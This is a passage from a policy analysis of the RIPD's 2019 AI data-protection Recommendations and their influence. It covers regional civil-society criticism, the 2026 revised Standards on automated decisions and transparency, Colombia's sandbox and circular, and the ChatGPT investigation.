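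Anonymisation, which Recommendation 9 encourages, makes this problem worse because a project that anonymises its data properly may no longer fall under data protection law at all. The model in Moreno Pabón's policing example would work just as badly with anonymous records, because it relies on where the police made arrests, not whom they arrested. At a meeting with the ICDPPC's working group in Tunis in June 2019, civil society participants warned that people often present anonymisation as a key solution when it is not sufficient. The Recommendations should have told developers to keep checking for group harm after anonymising data.

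There is still a good case for the RIPD's narrower approach. Its members have powers over personal data, and a duty they can enforce may help a loan applicant more than a broader principle that nobody can enforce. Several participants in Tunis wanted regulators to concentrate on enforcing existing law, and one doubted whether data protection authorities should deal with discrimination at all. Bitkom, a German industry association, similarly objected to assessing effects on groups, which it considered ambiguous and difficult to measure. Even some members of the ICDPPC's working group were wary of addressing inequality and environmental damage from a data protection perspective.

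The case for the broader approach is that the harm to the bus passengers is the same whether or not the city holds their names. A text about AI that ignores them is incomplete, and developers may wrongly conclude that a project without personal data is safe. Digital Europe, a technology industry group, told the ICDPPC that applying data protection principles to all AI would overstate the problem, because some systems use no personal data. That is a fair objection to stretching data protection law, but those systems may still need rules.

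It was sensible for a network of data protection authorities to start with existing duties. The Recommendations would have been clearer if they had also said which harms fell outside those duties and which other regulators might handle them. The ICDPPC had already acknowledged in its declaration that privacy authorities needed to work with authorities responsible for other human rights.

The EU has since added binding rules on AI systems to data protection law and voluntary ethics, through its AI Act of 2024. Remolina Angarita discusses the Act's prohibited practices, assessments of the impact on fundamental rights, and right to explanation.

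### What Latin American groups asked for

The most detailed regional criticism came before the RIPD texts. On 25 January 2019, nine digital rights groups, including Argentina's ADC, signed a joint response to the ICDPPC's consultation. They welcomed the declaration but thought it gave too little weight to unequal power, both between people and institutions and between rich and poor countries.

Above all, they demanded that the commissioners explicitly recognise groups especially vulnerable to AI. They gave three public-sector examples: software that Uruguay's interior ministry used to predict where crime would occur, a system for predicting teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta, and a new Chilean system for identifying children at risk. Critics of the Uruguayan software had said that such tools tend to copy biases in their training data and that authorities use them to justify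 policing poor neighbourhoods.

The companion guide partly meets this demand. Its warning about structural inequalities, which appears twice, is stronger than the declaration's general reference to effects on groups. The RIPD also named economic condition in its advice on discrimination. But the guide does not require anyone to identify the vulnerable groups a project might affect, or to ask them about it. The ten headings of the Recommendations do not mention such groups.

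The RIPD did less about governments' use of AI, even though all the examples came from governments. ADC and the other signatories wanted states to be transparent about an AI system from the time it was conceived and put out to tender, with audits by independent committees. The companion guide applies to public bodies and recommends impact assessments for public policies that use AI, but those bodies don't have to disclose the assessments unless a regulator asks for them.

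The Recommendations could have followed better examples. According to Mondaq, the Council of Europe wanted procurement rules to impose specific transparency duties on AI suppliers and to require a prior assessment of effects on human rights. Canada's directive, which the Recommendations appear to cite, requires federal departments to assess automated decision systems before using them and to add safeguards as the likely impact grows.

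The groups also argued that informed consent works poorly when even a system's designers cannot predict its effects. They wanted to keep consent, but they also wanted organisations to respect people's rights whether or not they had obtained it, much as employment law protects workers who have signed a contract. The guide largely meets this demand, because the RIPD says that controllers must follow all the data protection principles whichever legal basis they use. However, the guide also accepts tacit consent, which conflicts with the groups' position. In *El titular de datos personales, parte débil en tiempos de auge*, Albornoz (2021) also treats the data subject as the weaker party but still considers consent a legally relevant option.

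The groups also asked for independent supervisory authorities with enough money and trained staff, and for controls on the few large companies that hold most of the data. The companion guide does not really address either request. Advice to individual controllers was never likely to achieve them, though the RIPD's members could have made the first request to their own governments.

The groups were also cautious about "ethics by design", because they feared that dominant cultures of the Global North would decide whose ethics counted. They preferred international human rights law, which many countries had already accepted. The RIPD kept ethics by design in recommendation 3. Its companion guide gives priority to human rights instruments when discussing bias, but every outside source in the footnotes is European or from the OECD. Borrowing from Europe was reasonable for a network with European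 members and a model law that already followed the EU's. As a result, though, the guide contains none of the Latin American cases that the groups had described five months earlier.

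## What effect have they had since 2019?

No survey appears to have measured whether organisations follow the Recommendations, so the evidence of their effect comes from later texts and from regulators. That evidence is strongest when an author mentions the Recommendations by name, weaker when a regulator applies a duty that also exists in national law, and weakest when a rule only resembles them.

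### The revised Standards of 2026

The best evidence of their effect is the new version of the Standards, which the network's members approved in Cartagena de Indias on 26 May 2026. In the tenth recital, the RIPD states that it took both 2019 texts into account.

The network is citing its own work here, and the recital does not link any particular article to either text. Several of the ten recommendations have counterparts in the new AI provisions, including those on impact assessments, design, data quality and transparency. The details of these provisions are often closer to the companion guide, which had already advised controllers to explain a system's variables where possible.

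The new Standards are no more binding than the old ones, as the Argentine law firm Marval notes in *RIPD Advances Regional Data Privacy Agenda* (2026). According to the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, the network wanted the region's heads of state and government to adopt them at a summit in Madrid in the second half of 2026. Adoption would give the Standards political weight, but legislatures would still have to turn them into law.

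### What the new Standards require of AI

Article 16.2 requires controllers to tell people about automated decisions, the logic behind them and their consequences. If controllers use AI, they must also explain the system's role in the decision, the degree of automation, the main variables or criteria, and the system's relevant limitations. The lender from the earlier example might have to disclose that its model is less accurate for self-employed applicants, which it would otherwise have little reason to do.

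Article 17.2 deals with the reuse of old data. A controller may use data for a new purpose if it first checks that this purpose is compatible with the original one. The RIPD lists six factors to consider:

- the link between the two purposes
- the nature of the data
- the context in which the controller obtained them
- technical and organisational safeguards
- people's reasonable expectations
- governance, traceability and the protection of rights, particularly when the controller wants to train, adjust, validate or improve an AI system

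The lender still makes the first judgement, but an authority now has criteria for disagreeing with it. The compatibility test does not apply to processing based on consent. The lender could apply it to repayment records held under a loan contract, but would need a new legal basis to reuse shopping data that customers had agreed to share. As a side effect, companies that plan to train models later have a reason to avoid relying on consent at the start.

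Article 19 extends the data quality duty to a system's whole life, including the data used for training, validation, testing and operation. The data must be representative as well as accurate. This addresses the policing example, in which accurate arrest records still gave a misleading picture. Controllers must also take steps against manifestly false results, and that wording is broad enough to cover a chatbot that invents facts about a real person.

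The boldest provision, Article 28.3, makes the right to object unconditional when a controller relies on legitimate interests to develop or operate an AI system. Normally, someone who objects to processing based on legitimate interests must give reasons connected with her own situation, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds. Under Article 28.3, a past borrower could keep her file out of such a system's training data without explaining why.

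The next paragraph weakens this right. It recommends that controllers make objections effective, but also that they take into account cases where it is not technically or materially feasible to delete the data or stop using them completely. A company that has already trained its model will probably say that this exception applies. The right is therefore most useful to people who hear about the project before training begins.

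Article 38 adds supervision, traceability, documentation and risk management to privacy by design. Article 41 keeps the duty to assess high-risk processing in advance and now lists AI among the technologies that need particular attention. In addition to the elements described earlier, the assessment must set out how the controller will govern and supervise the AI system.

The controller should also ask data subjects for their opinion where appropriate, which partly meets what the Latin American digital rights groups wanted in 2019. If the assessment shows a high risk without suitable measures to reduce it, the controller must consult the authority before starting. The threshold for requiring an assessment is still higher than in the companion guide.

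Article 34.3 would also require the lender's contract with an AI supplier to oblige the supplier to provide enough information about the system's operation, limitations and data quality for the lender to meet its own duties. Article 13.1 would require the lender to obtain any consent through a statement or a clear affirmative action, so the network has moved away from the tacit consent in its companion guide.

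### Automated decisions under Article 29

The 2017 version of Article 29 applied to decisions based only on automated processing, so a lender could avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal and saying that a person had decided. The 2026 version covers decisions based "exclusively or essentially" on automation, which includes refusals by an employee who confirms 150 a day after glancing at the model's scores.

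The RIPD does not define "essentially". Suppose the employee overturns five of the 150 refusals. The lender would call this real human judgement, but an applicant might answer that the model still decides almost every case. To settle this, an authority would probably need to know how long the employee spends on each file, what information she sees and whether her employer discourages disagreement.

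The drafting is also uneven. A separate sentence protects children from decisions based "only" on automated processing unless there are reinforced safeguards. If a decision about a child is essentially but not entirely automated, only the general protection applies, although the RIPD presumably meant to protect children more.

The three exceptions are the same as in 2017: a contract, authorisation by national law, and consent. Protection has improved for people whose cases fall under the contract or consent exception. They have a right to intervention by someone who can understand the main basis of the system, evaluate its results critically and depart from them, giving reasons. An employee who sees only a score of 47 and a recommendation to refuse would not meet this standard.

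The applicant can also ask for the main criteria and the factors that determined the decision, which is an improvement on the 2017 wording. In the earlier example, where she had just moved house, the average weight of a missed payment would not be an adequate answer, because a larger deduction determined her result.

As in 2017, none of these safeguards applies to decisions authorised by law. Suppose a statute allows a welfare agency to stop payments on the basis of a fraud score. The recipient cannot use Article 29 to demand a human reviewer, an explanation of her case or a chance to contest the result. She has several other rights under the 2026 Standards:

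- She can ask for her data and correct mistakes.
- The agency must give her the general information in Article 16.2.
- If the agency relies on its public powers, she can object because of her particular situation, although the agency can refuse on compelling grounds.
- The ban on discriminatory automated processing still applies.
- She can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

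These rights may help her if the agency has a wrong address or income figure. They help much less if the data are correct but the model's inference from them is bad, because nobody at the agency has to reconsider the decision. The statute could provide for a review, but Article 29 does not require one. Article 6 asks legislators to include safeguards when they limit data protection, but it mentions only safeguards against improper access and transfers.

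This gap is serious because governments are the most likely to rely on a statute. The RIPD should have closed it by including the companion guide's broader right to human intervention in Article 29.

### Where the changes came from

Remolina Angarita set out much of the reasoning behind the revision in a report for the Ibero-American General Secretariat. He considered an update urgent because the 2017 text did not cover problems created by AI systems that make decisions from large volumes of data, or by technologies that read or alter brain activity. His main concerns about AI were poor or biased data, faults in algorithms, and decisions that the people affected could not understand.

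Remolina Angarita cites the Recommendations for a definition of algorithms, but he names three other documents, all from 2023 or 2024, as models for his draft articles. The Recommendations may also have influenced the draft indirectly, through the UN privacy expert's 2023 report, which drew on them. He quotes that report's advice to put explainability into legislation and proposes a right to explanation himself.

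His version would have applied to any decision affecting a person, whatever its legal basis. The welfare recipient would have received an explanation specific to her case, and a named human would have been able to push for a review of the decision, which would have closed most of the gap for her. The RIPD adopted parts of the idea in Articles 16 and 29 but did not create a separate right.

It also left out his list of prohibited practices, which he took from the EU's AI Act. The list included social scoring, the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. His draft of Article 29 changed only the paragraph on discrimination, where the RIPD accepted his addition of brain data. The word "essentially" and the new standard for human review therefore came from elsewhere, and it is not clear who proposed them.

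### Colombia's sandbox and circular

Outside the network's own documents, the clearest use of the Recommendations is in Colombia. The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio cites them by title in the April 2021 plan for its advisory scheme, or "sandbox". Colombia's 2012 data protection statute does not include privacy by design, so the Recommendations gave the authority a text on the subject that the region's regulators had approved.

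Colombia's authority may also have influenced the Recommendations. In 2019 it published three guides, on e-commerce, marketing and international transfers, which recommended privacy by design and impact assessments. It describes the Recommendations as repeating that advice. By this account, they gave regional backing to what the authority was already telling Colombian companies.

The sandbox was also limited to AI projects in e-commerce, advertising or marketing that were still at the design stage and had not processed any personal data. The lender's scoring model would not have qualified. Participants were to receive free, non-binding advice for at least a year from July 2021, and they remained subject to the law throughout. The plan is good evidence that a regulator adopted the Recommendations, but it doesn't show that any company changed its product because of them.

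Colombia's later circular on AI has more legal force but a weaker connection to the Recommendations. The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio issued the *Lineamientos sobre el Tratamiento de Datos personales en Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) under its statutory power to instruct the organisations it supervises. The circular cites Colombian statutes and court rulings and the OECD's definition of an AI system, but neither the RIPD nor the 2019 texts.

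The 2024 circular requires an impact study when an AI product is likely to put people at high risk. The authority's 2021 sandbox plan had only advised one. The study must have the same three parts as in the sandbox plan, described in almost the same words, and the lists of security threats also match. The authority very probably reused its own sandbox text, which attributed the advice to both the RIPD and the authority.

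The Colombian authority's circular is the most plausible example of the Recommendations influencing a binding rule, but it is not conclusive, because the authority helped write the Recommendations and could have issued the same circular without them.

The circular is stricter than the 2026 Standards in two respects. It requires organisations to refrain from processing if the possible harm is uncertain, or to take precautions against serious and irreversible damage. Remolina Angarita proposed a precautionary principle in nearly identical language, but the RIPD did not include it.

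The circular also warns that information cannot be used freely merely because it is on the internet. Anyone who collects private, semi-private or sensitive data online needs the person's prior, express and informed authorisation. Under the 2026 Standards, a developer could argue that it has a legitimate interest in training on such data, at least if the data are not sensitive, and leave it to people to object.

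### The ChatGPT investigation

The network's best-known action on AI is its coordinated investigation of ChatGPT, announced on 8 May 2023. According to DataGuidance, the network was concerned about the legal basis for processing, data subjects' rights, transfers to third parties without permission, weak age controls and doubtful security. The network advised users to read the privacy policy before giving ChatGPT personal data.

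When it announced the Colombian part of the investigation, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (2023) said it was working with 15 other authorities and wanted to establish whether OpenAI had taken measures to satisfy the principle of demonstrated accountability. Recommendation 4 covers the same principle, but the Superintendencia was applying Colombia's 2012 statute, and the principle was part of Colombian law well before 2019. The other concerns would arise in almost any investigation of an online service.

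There is therefore no proof that the RIPD relied on the 2019 texts. They may have helped by giving the authorities a shared vocabulary, but the ChatGPT investigation would have made sense without them. Its results are also unclear. The Digital Policy Alert tracker's entry, *Announced Ibero-American Network coordinated action in investigation into ChatGPT data processing practices*, gives the status as "under deliberation".

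Other national measures provide even weaker evidence. EY (2025) lists two Argentine measures from 2023, a set of recommendations for trustworthy AI and a programme on transparency and data protection in the use of AI. Both cover subjects in the Recommendations, but so do many texts from other parts of the world. Ecuador's data protection authority, the SPDP, cites the network's 2017 Standards in the recitals to a legal act. This suggests that national regulators use the RIPD's non-binding texts, but it is not evidence that they use the two on AI.

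### Does guidance without monitoring change anything?

One objection to the Recommendations is that nobody checks whether organisations follow them. Marval's *Ibero-American Data Protection Network XXII Meeting* reports that the network decided at its 2025 meeting to create a data protection observatory. But the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio describes it as a tool for analysis and foresight, which is different from monitoring compliance.

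Remolina Angarita warns that modernising the Standards will not have immediate effects by itself. Countries also have to amend their laws, or pass one if they have none, and then fund their authorities and design workable policies. This applies even more to the Recommendations, which do not offer legislators a model law.

Guidance can still supply wording for later rules. A regulator drafting an instruction on impact assessments can start from a text that its peers have already approved, which saves time and makes the rule easier to defend. The sandbox, the circular and the 2026 Standards all fit this account to some extent. The circular came five years after the Recommendations and the new Standards came seven years after, so a lack of visible effects in the first year or two would have been weak evidence that the Recommendations had no influence.

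The reply is only partly convincing. Most of the examples come from Colombia or from the network itself, and the same few experts worked on several of the texts. Drafters could also have found similar wording in European law or the OECD's principles. The Recommendations probably sped up some rules or made them more alike, but it is hard to name one that would not exist without them.

The available enforcement figures also do not show what effect the recommendations have had. Remolina Angarita collected what he could from the authorities' reports and the press. In 2023, Spain imposed 357 penalties worth more than €16 million, Colombia imposed 93 penalties worth about 4.9 billion pesos and issued 2,508 administrative orders, and Peru's fines exceeded 7.6 million soles. He found no public information for Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala or Honduras.

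These totals cover data protection in general, and he warns that the authorities' reports are not comparable. Some authorities do not publish annual reports. A high number of fines could mean that a regulator is active or that the companies it regulates behave badly. The totals cannot show whether the Recommendations improved compliance, because they include no separate figures for AI and none from before 2019.

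One case in his survey does concern AI directly. Brazil's authority suspended the part of Meta's privacy policy that allowed it to train generative AI on personal data, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais for non-compliance. Meta then paused its generative AI tools in the country. The order quickly changed a large company's behaviour, and no one has shown that the Recommendations have had a similar effect.

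### Changes to the authorities

Any effect the 2019 texts have on companies also depends on regulators who can act on them. Ecuador's national data protection authority, the SPDP, became a full voting member of the RIPD in May 2024. In 2025, however, Mexico abolished the INAI, the autonomous institute that had drafted the 2017 Standards, and transferred its data protection work to a ministry, the Secretariat of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance.

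Mexico still has a data protection law, so the regulator can still investigate a private lender. The change is more worrying for people with complaints about the government, because the regulator is now part of the same executive branch as many of the bodies it investigates. A ministry may be reluctant to tell another to switch off a fraud-detection system that saves money.

Article 42 of the 2026 Standards calls for authorities with full autonomy, their own budget and leaders whom the government can dismiss only for serious reasons. The RIPD also allows "functionally effective" autonomy where the highest degree is not feasible. Some flexibility was probably unavoidable, since Colombia's authority is attached to the executive. But a government could use the phrase "functionally effective" to defend replacing an independent regulator with a ministry.
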